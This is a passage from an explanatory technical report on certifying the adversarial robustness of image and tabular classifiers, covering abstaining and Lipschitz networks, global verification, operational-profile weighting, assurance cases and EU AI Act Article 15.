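The 5% limit isn't guaranteed to hold within each class either. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes were equally common, false approvals could affect every image in 50 of them without breaking the limit. To see how false approvals vary by class, Zargarbashi and colleagues counted the unaltered CIFAR-10 images that ProxC approved but full smoothing didn't certify at r = 0.12. These made up 3.8% of approvals for ships but about 12% for cats and deer. Some of these images may still be robust.

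An unlucky calibration set can also push the error rate above its target. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, the target for unaltered images was 2.97%. Over 500 random calibration sets of 500 images each, the measured rate averaged 2.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points. Many sets therefore exceeded the target. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation.

The most important loss is that the guarantee depends on D again. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the attacker must not control the distribution of the originals, a condition that full smoothing does not have. An attacker who can choose the original may pick a type of input on which ProxC often fails, and the 5% limit then no longer applies.

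ProxC can still be reasonable to use where occasional false approvals are tolerable. Its developers suggest using it to audit large datasets and monitor robustness. They also attacked CIFAR-10 images with a method designed to defeat smoothing, and the average rate of false approvals was below 1% at radii from 0.06 to 0.5. A stronger attack might cause more false approvals, but the 5% limit would still hold on average.

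ProxC can also run the full certificate on inputs that its quick test rejects. On ImageNet, this raised the approved share to 72.35% and needed an average of 829 runs per image. That share is 2.29 points higher than with full smoothing alone because it includes images that the quick test approved but the full certificate would have rejected. The guarantee therefore remains marginal. An operator who wants a guarantee for each input could instead run the full certificate only on inputs that pass the quick test and abstain on the rest. With the same figures, that would take about 1,150 runs per image and certify about 54% of images.

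## Proving robustness for every input

A robustness guarantee for every possible input would need no test sample and would hold for any input an attacker chose. In its simplest form, it requires the label to stay the same within distance r of every input, which no useful classifier can achieve.

### Every classifier has a boundary

Izza and Marques-Silva give a short proof that a classifier cannot be robust at every input. Suppose input a has label A and input b has a different label. On the straight line from a to b, let z be the point where the unbroken run of label A starting at a ends. Label A occurs at z or just before it, and another label occurs at z or just after it. Whatever label z has, a different one occurs arbitrarily close by, so ρ(f, z) = 0. The proof works for any classifier that uses at least two labels, as long as every point on the line is a possible input.

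The same problem arises for stored images, whose pixel values change in whole steps. We can turn one image into another by changing one pixel value by one step at a time. If the classifier labels the two images differently, the label must change somewhere along the way, so some image has an adversarial example that differs from it by one step in one pixel value.

Such inputs are also easy to find with a binary search. The search starts with two CIFAR-10 images that the network labels differently and tests the image halfway between them. The midpoint's label must differ from that of at least one of the two images, so the search keeps a pair with different labels and repeats. The original images differ by at most 255 in any pixel value, so after five halvings the remaining pair differs by at most 8. Five runs of the network are therefore enough to refute the global claim at the usual L∞ radius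 of 8/255.

Izza and Marques-Silva searched for counterexamples to robustness in 13 binarized networks, whose weights take only two or three values. A solver running on a laptop found a counterexample for every network, even when it could change only a single pixel value. The search usually took a few seconds and never more than 158 seconds.

They conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". They are criticizing a definition by Cohen and colleagues, who call a classifier certifiably robust if one can easily obtain a guarantee for any input. A single boundary input is enough to violate the literal definition, but Cohen and colleagues' own method, randomized smoothing, abstains on such inputs.

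The plain definition is also too strict. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* that only a network that gives every input the same label could satisfy it. A picture halfway between a 3 and an 8 has no clear label, and a digit reader doesn't need to be stable there, so a useful definition has to leave such inputs out.

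### Abstaining near the boundary

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* adds an "abstain" label. The classifier is globally robust at radius r if, for any two inputs within r of each other, it gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. A strip of abstentions at least r wide has to separate regions with different labels.

To decide when to abstain, the method needs a limit on how fast each score can change. Let yᵢ be the score of label i, and let Kᵢ be the most that this score can change per unit of distance, anywhere in the input space. If j is the label with the highest score, then moving the input by r lowers yⱼ by at most Kⱼ·r and raises a rival's score by at most Kᵢ·r. The network therefore gives "abstain" the score

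max over i ≠ j of [ yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·r ]

and returns j only if yⱼ is higher.

Suppose inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, label A has the score 1 − x and label B has the score x. The boundary is at 0.5, and both values of K are 1. With r = 0.1, the score for abstaining is the lower of the two scores plus 0.2:

| Input | Score of A | Score of B | Score of "abstain" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | A |
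| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | Abstain |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | Abstain |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | B |

The classifier abstains on inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. Every input it classifies is therefore at least 0.1 from the boundary at 0.5, so any two inputs it classifies differently are at least 0.2 apart.

Any classifier that answers only when the original network is robust at r is globally robust at 2r. Suppose two inputs are at most 2r apart and both get an answer. The point halfway between them is within r of each, so the original network gives it the same label as both, and the two answers must agree.

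If the limit on the slopes is too high, the guarantee still holds but the classifier abstains more often. In the example, a developer who could prove only that both values of K are at most 2 would have to add 0.4 instead of 0.2. The classifier would then abstain on inputs between 0.3 and 0.7. For uniformly distributed inputs, the abstention rate would rise from 20% to 40%.

The method limits how much a neural network can stretch a distance by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch it. If three layers stretch distances by at most 2, 1.5 and 1, the network stretches them by at most 3. This limit is often far too high, because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the limit was more than 10 million, which would make the network abstain on practically every input.

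Training can fix this because "abstain" is never the correct label of a training image, so the network learns to reduce its slopes until it can assign a class. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the limit on the slope fell to 15.8. A search found a slope of at least 11.0 somewhere in the input space, so the limit was at most 44% above the true maximum.

The trained network labelled 77.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without the check, and its certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.141 was 58.4%. Randomized smoothing reached 64.2%, though each of its certificates has a small chance of being wrong. The network certified all 10,000 test images in 0.4 seconds, while smoothing took more than ten hours, because the network's slopes don't have to be measured again for each image.

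### Networks with a built-in limit

Researchers call networks with a known limit on their slopes Lipschitz networks. Many newer designs set the limit at 1 in advance by using only layers that cannot increase distances. One way is to keep each layer's weight matrix orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects its input without stretching it. If the scores as a whole never move farther than the input does, the certified L2 radius is

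(highest score − second-highest score) / √2

A margin of 0.2 gives a radius of 0.141. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues compares an ordinary network with a Lipschitz network around one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but this fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Certified accuracy has improved considerably. Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1%, from a 2024 paper, as the best result for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141. Brau and colleagues report that adding artificially generated training images has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. They also describe two later designs, BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026). LipNeXt extends the approach to networks with a billion parameters.

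However, 0.141 is a small radius. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each value to change by about 0.65 on the 0–255 scale. The usual L∞ test allows each value to change by up to 8.

The approach also doesn't yet suit every kind of network. Transformers, the design behind most language models, use attention layers, and the output of a standard attention layer can change arbitrarily fast as its input changes. Researchers have built modified attention layers that limit this rate, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

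Certificates can also be wrong if the calculated limit on how far a layer can stretch distances is too low. The usual way to calculate this limit, the power method, starts with a random vector and improves it step by step. No vector stretches by more than the true maximum, so stopping early gives a limit that is too low and certificates that are too large. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the maximum from above, so stopping early only loses some certificates. Even with a correct limit, a certificate can fail if the computer rounds numbers too coarsely. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt, which uses reduced precision to save computation.

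### Guaranteeing only confident answers

Another way around the boundary is to make a promise only about confident answers. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues require that, for every x and every x′ within r of x,

if the confidence at x is above κ, then f(x′) = f(x)

The condition doesn't require the network to be confident about x′, so every input the network classifies confidently has to be at least r from the boundary. This version can apply to an existing network, whereas abstention works well only if training has kept the slopes low. A verifier may be able to prove that high confidence implies robustness for a particular network, even though it doesn't in general.

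The proof is harder than for a single input. An ordinary verifier knows x and searches for x′, but here both are unknown. The verifier therefore works with two copies of the network, one for x and one for x′, and adds three conditions:

1. No value in x′ differs from the same value in x by more than r.
2. The first copy's confidence is above κ.
3. The two copies return different labels.

If the verifier proves that no pair of inputs meets all three conditions, the guarantee holds for every input. Any pair it finds is a counterexample.

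The second copy makes the search much larger. In these networks, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, and in the worst case a verifier has to consider every combination. A network with 50 neurons has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, and two copies have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Solvers can rule out most of these in groups, but proving robustness for every input is still difficult, even for networks small enough to check easily at one input.

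Athavale and colleagues tested networks with at most 50 neurons on four tables of data about people. One network rated bank customers as good or bad credit risks and was 71% accurate. The verifier found counterexamples for it at thresholds below 0.7 and proved it robust above 0.75. For the other three networks, the verifier proved robustness at thresholds above 0.5 in 50 seconds or less.

The same method can check whether changing only a person's ethnicity can alter a prediction. On a network trained to predict reoffending, the verifier found a counterexample at a threshold of 0.99 in 26 seconds, but took almost three hours to prove that none existed above 0.999.

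The method is also less suited to tasks with many labels. Verifiers of this kind can't handle the exact formula that turns scores into confidence, so Athavale and colleagues replaced it with an approximation made of straight segments. With two labels, the approximation understates confidence by at most 0.01. For a digit reader with ten labels, that limit rises to 0.51 by their error formula, so a proof might cover far fewer answers than the network's true confidence would justify.

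Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid this problem by measuring confidence as the margin between the highest score and the next. They search for the lowest safe threshold instead of testing one chosen in advance. Their verifier, VHAGaR, bounds this threshold from below and above. A confident input with an adversarial example rules out every threshold up to its margin, and a proof that some higher threshold is safe gives the upper bound.

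Two ideas speed up the search. VHAGaR first works out how the two copies must relate. For example, if the change only darkens some pixels, a neuron that adds up those pixels can't have a higher value in the second copy. It then runs an attack to look for the most confident inputs with adversarial examples, so the solver can skip thresholds that are too low. Together, these ideas made the search about 79 times faster.

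Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons and stopped each search after three hours. The gap between the highest threshold ruled out and the lowest one proved safe averaged 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an existing verifier. The method also lets a developer tolerate some mistakes, which usually allows a lower threshold. For example, a proof might permit a dog to be misclassified as a cat but not as a truck.

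### Limiting how far the outputs move

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, bound changes in the network's outputs instead of its labels. They look for the smallest number B such that moving any input by at most r changes an output by at most B. Outputs change gradually even where the label flips, so the bound can also cover inputs at the decision boundary.

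They also compare two copies of the network, but they keep track of the difference between the copies at every neuron. A small example in the paper shows why this helps. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and r is 0.1. The network computes

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 0.5x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + x₂)
- output = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

Analyzing the copies separately shows only that h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1.5 in each copy. The output then has the same range, so this analysis can only show that it changes by at most 1.5. Tracking the differences between the copies gives a much tighter bound. The expression x₁ + 0.5x₂ can change by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and taking the maximum with zero can't increase a difference, so h₁ changes by at most 0.15. The same holds for h₂, so the output changes by at most 0.30, compared with an exact maximum of 0.20.

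On larger networks, the method analyses a few layers at a time and replaces most of the on-or-off choices with simpler linear limits. This makes B somewhat too high but saves a lot of time. The first four networks below predict the fuel consumption of cars, and the last classifies MNIST digits with r = 2/255.

| Hidden neurons | Faster of two exact methods | Wang and colleagues' method | True B | Proved B |
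|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
| 16 | 0.8 seconds | 1 second | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | 74 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | Over 24 hours | 50 seconds | At least 0.0452 | 0.0731 |
| 5,824 | No result | 3.5 hours | At least 0.519 | 1.521 |

For a classifier, limits on how much the scores can change give a confidence threshold. In the digit reader, a change to the input within r can shift one score by at most 1.521 and another by at most 1.175. If the first score exceeds the second by more than the sum of these limits, 2.696, no change within r can reverse their order. A full guarantee for a label needs such a margin over each of the other nine.

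A limit on outputs is more directly useful when the network's output is a quantity. Wang and colleagues studied a simulated car that follows another car, with a network estimating the distance between them from camera images. The control system stays safe if the estimate is off by no more than 0.14. They proved that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 shifts the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's error without such changes was at most 0.0730, which gives a total of 0.1298, below the 0.14 limit.

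The proof covers only the 0.0568 figure. The 0.0730 figure was the largest error in a dataset, so a new image could produce a larger one. The conclusion that the car is safe therefore still depends on a sample, even though the robustness result doesn't. The error never exceeded 0.14 in more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with attacks of that size, but about 17% of simulations reached an unsafe state with pixel changes of up to 10/255.

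### Paying for inputs that never occur

All these proofs cover every image in the input space, and almost all of those images are meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen say their guarantee could in theory be limited to meaningful images, but that would require a formal description of which images are meaningful, and usually none exists.

Extending the guarantee to noise images takes computing time and makes the guarantee less useful. If the classifier is confident about even one noise image that has an adversarial example, the threshold must be higher than that image's margin. A classifier that abstains below the threshold will then refuse to classify some photographs whose labels no attacker could have changed. This may explain part of the ninefold gap between VHAGaR's thresholds and those estimated from a dataset, but nobody knows how much.

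Lipschitz networks have a similar drawback, because the steepest slope anywhere determines the certificates everywhere. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 15.8, a search around individual images found slopes of only 3.7 on average. If those are close to the true local slopes, a typical certificate could have been about four times larger. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* proves that this loss can be avoided. Whenever slopes measured around each of a finite set of inputs are enough to certify them all, another classifier gives the same labels and can certify them with a single limit for the whole space. The theorem doesn't show that training will find that classifier.

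A developer who knows something about the inputs can reduce the computation the proof requires. In the car example, Wang and colleagues gave each pixel its own lower and upper limits instead of allowing the full range from black to white. These limits are easier to justify for a fixed sensor than for a service that accepts any file, because an attacker can send that service an image outside them.

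### How often the classifier answers

A classifier that always abstains is globally robust at every radius, and a confidence guarantee holds for any network whose confidence never reaches the threshold. How useful a global proof is therefore depends on how often the classifier answers on real inputs and how often those answers are right.

Tobler and colleagues' results show how much this can vary. They trained three networks with the method from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* and checked the answers with their formally verified program. If each network abstains whenever the program can't certify an answer, the results on 10,000 test images are:

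| Dataset and L2 radius | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 0.34% | 4.26% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 4.11% | 16.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 10.17% | 53.88% |

All three networks have the same kind of guarantee, each at its own radius. The MNIST network would be usable for many purposes. The CIFAR-10 network abstains on more than half of its images and misclassifies 22% of the rest. Other designs do much better on CIFAR-10, but the proof alone would not show the difference.

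These percentages are estimates from a sample, so they may not hold for different kinds of inputs. The guarantee still holds, because the classifier is robust at any input it answers, even one unlike anything in the test set.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* acknowledges that abstaining in this way is equivalent to certifying each input as it arrives and answering only if the check succeeds. An operator who does this with a reliable certifier therefore already has a globally robust system. With the global proof, each check takes little computation because most of the work is done before deployment. For the three networks above, calculating the limits took between 17 minutes and 19 hours, and certifying an answer then took about 8 milliseconds.

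As with certificates computed on arrival, the guarantee covers originals an attacker picks, but it doesn't help if the network already mislabels the original. In the CIFAR-10 results above, about one test image in ten gets a wrong label that is certified.

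## Using a robustness figure in a safety or compliance case

Makers of safety-critical systems usually have to present an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to evidence. One claim might be that the camera in a delivery van rarely misreads a speed limit sign. An assessor has to decide whether a robustness figure counts as evidence for that claim.

### Objections from vehicle safety

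In their note on formal verification in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), Khlaaf and Ryan could not find any safety claim about an autonomous vehicle that pointwise robustness would support. They argue that nobody can list all the inputs a vehicle will meet, that the distance between two inputs is a poor measure of how different they look to people, and that the usual test assumes a narrow kind of attacker.

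A list of images on which a classifier is robust doesn't show that it will be robust on every image a car meets. A random sample can still limit q, the share of images on which it isn't robust. If 299 randomly chosen images produce no failures, q is below 1% with 95% confidence. But a 1% limit is of little use for a car that processes many images a second, and it may not hold when the season, city or camera changes the distribution of road scenes.

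The objection to distance would stand even if engineers could test every image in the world, because it concerns which changes a robustness figure covers, not which starting images. Of two images at the same distance from a photograph, one can look identical to it and the other visibly altered. Khlaaf and Ryan add that changing the radius doesn't solve this. The objection has less force when the radius isn't based on what people can see. If a camera's electronic noise never exceeds 2 steps out of 255 per pixel value, an L∞ radius of 2/255 covers all of it.

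The objection to the attacker model does concern untested inputs, because a real attacker may choose the starting image.

Khlaaf and Ryan also complained that nobody had shown how to apply verification to real-time systems. That complaint is weaker now because some networks can certify an image in milliseconds, though only at small radii.

Their conclusion is right for a broad claim, such as that a car recognises signs safely, but it doesn't hold for every claim. A figure for a radius of 2/255 can support the narrower claim that camera noise seldom changes a sign's label on the roads the sample came from. The rest of the case needs other evidence. TIGARS recommends safety monitors and diverse components, so that less depends on any one network. It also recommends formal specifications for the parts of a vehicle that allow them, such as planning. Researchers could verify a network for ACAS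 Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, because a lookup table already defined what the network should do, but no such table exists for camera images.

### Weighting by use

Even the narrow claim needs a sample that matches the roads where the vans will drive. Reliability engineers describe those conditions with an operational profile, which gives the frequency of each kind of input in use. It is an estimate of D for one application. If region i of the input space supplies a share wᵢ of the inputs, and a share qᵢ of those are fragile, the overall adversarial frequency is

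q = Σᵢ wᵢ · qᵢ

Suppose a tester samples 1,000 images of signs in each of three conditions, and a complete verifier finds 10, 50 and 300 of them fragile, respectively. Two companies want to use the same sign reader, one for daytime deliveries and the other mainly at night.

| Region | Fragile share | Share of day fleet's inputs | Share of night fleet's inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 1% | 90% | 20% |
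| Rain by day | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| Night | 30% | 1% | 60% |
| Overall q | | 1.65% | 19.2% |

For the day fleet, q is 0.90% + 0.45% + 0.30% = 1.65%. The plain average of the three regions is 12%, far too high for the day fleet and too low for the night fleet. An attacker who can choose when to act would choose the night, when 30% of inputs are fragile for either fleet.

The weights can be as uncertain as the test results. The sampling margin on the day fleet's 1.65% is about 0.6 percentage points. If the fleet did 3% of its driving at night instead of 1%, and correspondingly less in dry daylight, q would rise to 2.23%, also a change of about 0.6 points. More testing would narrow the sampling margin but wouldn't correct the weights.

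Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, turned this idea into a procedure for estimating the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same true label.
2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use. This needs data from operation, but not labels.
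3. Draw random points in each cell and count how many the classifier mislabels.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add up the results.

The first step partly addresses another TIGARS complaint, that the neighbourhoods in robustness tests are arbitrary, because the size of a cell depends on how close together differently labelled inputs can be. A longer version of the work, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), used a radius of 0.1 for CIFAR-10, about three times the usual 8/255.

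Zhao and colleagues applied the procedure to points in a square and, with shortcuts, to two image collections:

| Data | Ordinary test error | Average error over cells | Error weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the square, the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the middle, where inputs are most common, so weighting raises the error rate by about 60%. For MNIST, weighting cuts the error rate by two-thirds.

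The error bars need more caution than the estimates. For the points in the square, Zhao and colleagues report an estimate of 0.4891% and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate. With their printed variance of 0.000004, the bound would be about 0.88%. The published bound fits only if they left out the square root or if the printed variance is a standard deviation.

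The procedure can also give a perfect score to a cell where the classifier is consistently wrong. Most cells contain no labelled data, so the tester takes the classifier's most common answer in such a cell as the true label. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and suggest asking people to label inputs from suspect regions. They also concede that training data may not match the inputs seen in use, because developers often collect similar numbers of examples for each class.

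Images have far too many cells to test them all, so Zhao and colleagues used a second network to compress the images and tested only the most common cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. A cautious tester can count every input in the remaining cells as an error. Because the third step uses random points, the result doesn't apply to an attacker who searches each cell for the worst point. To account for such an attacker, a tester would need the fragile share of each region, as in the example of the two fleets.

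Dong and colleagues show how to use a robustness estimate in an assurance case. Engineers first list the hazards of the whole system, then use a fault tree to work out how often each component may fail. This gives a maximum error rate for the classifier, which they compare with the estimate. They still need to decide how much risk to tolerate for the whole system, and Dong and colleagues suggest requiring the system to be at least as safe as a human or a system without AI.

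### A tolerated failure rate set in advance

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage test. First, a public authority publishes the failure probability it will tolerate and the range of input changes the system must withstand. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents a society accepts. Second, the developer calculates an upper bound on the failure rate using gRoMA, which extrapolates from the effects of random noise. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the tolerated probability. The developer must repeat the test after a material update.

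Setting the limits before testing stops a developer from picking a radius at which the system happens to pass. It also separates the measurement from the question of how much risk is acceptable, which engineering can't settle.

The case study is an automatic emergency braking system that has to detect pedestrians. Levy and Perl take their limit from aviation, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of operation, and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and thermal noise in the sensor. Each condition has a weight ωᵢ for how often it occurs, much as in an operational profile:

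Σᵢ ωᵢ · P(failure under condition i) ≤ 10⁻⁹

This sum leaves out failures that happen only when conditions combine, such as glare on a scratched lens. The case study also contains no measurements. It describes how the test would run, but gives no sample size, failure rate or verdict.

A limit of 10⁻⁹ is probably out of reach for such a test. Even a tester who counted failures and found none would need 4.6 billion independent trials to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁹. Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl use, needs more than 2 × 10¹⁸ images if each image's score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. gRoMA needs fewer only because it assumes normality, and 1,000 noisy copies are too few to test its assumptions six standard deviations from the mean, where the tail probability of a normal distribution is about 10⁻⁹.

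The units don't match either, because the limit is per hour and the test is per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a single missed image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 10⁻¹⁴. A braking system may still work safely after one missed image, but the case study doesn't explain how to convert between the two rates.

Levy and Perl cite a comparison on small collision-avoidance networks in which RoMA, the method behind gRoMA, came within 1% of the exact failure probabilities. This is good evidence that the method is accurate enough when the tolerated failure probability is a few per cent. If the limit is 10⁻⁹, an error of even 0.01 percentage points would be 100,000 times the limit. For a limit of 1%, the Hoeffding calculation requires about 23,000 images if none shows any failures, which is feasible.

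Levy and Perl explicitly exclude malicious attacks. Their method treats failures as random events, as aviation does with faults, so a system could pass even if an attacker can easily fool it. They also exclude inputs outside the agreed range, and suggest that a monitor switch the vehicle to a safe fallback when such an input appears. They still offer the certificate as evidence of compliance with Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers attacks as well as accidental errors.

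### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. It sets no number for robustness, such as a distance, radius or failure rate, and specifies no test. Providers have to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

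The Act also uses some terms differently from machine-learning research, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses. Paragraph 4 uses "robustness" in connection with errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter and requires measures against them "where appropriate". Levy and Perl's certificate could therefore help a provider with paragraph 4 but not with the attacks in paragraph 5.

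Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left its wording unchanged but set new dates. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

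The amendment also lets a system meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 by meeting certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It lets the Commission limit the Article 15 requirements for products whose own legislation already gives equivalent protection. The AI Act leaves cars mostly to sector legislation, so Article 15 would not apply directly to the braking system in the case study.

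Technical standards could still set a number. A system that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one such standard so far, on quality management. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards institute, shows that work on a separate European robustness standard began on 4 August 2026. DIN also lists a draft that covers accuracy and robustness together. Until such a standard is ready, providers have to make their own case that their level of robustness is appropriate.

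### A model statement

The statement below is for a hypothetical sign reader in delivery vans, which uses a Lipschitz network and abstains when it can't certify a label. On 2,000 test images, it gave 1,540 certified answers, of which 1,500 were correct and 40 were wrong, and abstained on the other 460.

The interval for the worst class is wider than the usual 95% interval. With ten classes, one may score badly by chance, so the tester uses a 99.5% interval for each, which gives at least 95% confidence for all ten together.

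| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Sign reader 4.1, which distinguishes ten speed limits. |
| Distribution | Signs that 300 vans pass on daytime routes in Hamburg from September to November, without snow. |
| Sample | 2,000 images from 2,000 different journeys. The tester drew them at random before the test, and nobody used them for training or tuning. |
| Radius | L2 distance of 0.141, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this is about 0.65 steps out of 255 per value. |
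| Proof or attack | A proof for each certified image. As a check on the program, AutoAttack searched around all 1,540 certified images and found no adversarial example within the radius. |
| Result, with 95% intervals | Correct and certified: 75.0% (73.1–76.9%). Wrong but certified: 2.0% (1.4–2.7%). No answer: 23.0% (21.2–24.8%). |
| Worst class | 30 km/h: 80 of 160 images correct and certified, or 50% (39–61%). |
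| Who picks the input | The percentages hold for signs that the vans meet by chance. If an attacker picks the sign or the image, each certificate still holds within the radius, but the percentages do not. |
| Changes not covered | Stickers, dirt, glare and any other change larger than the radius. |
| Uncertified images | The reader gives no answer. The van uses the speed limit from its map and alerts the driver. |
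| When to test again | After any change to the network, the camera or the routes. |
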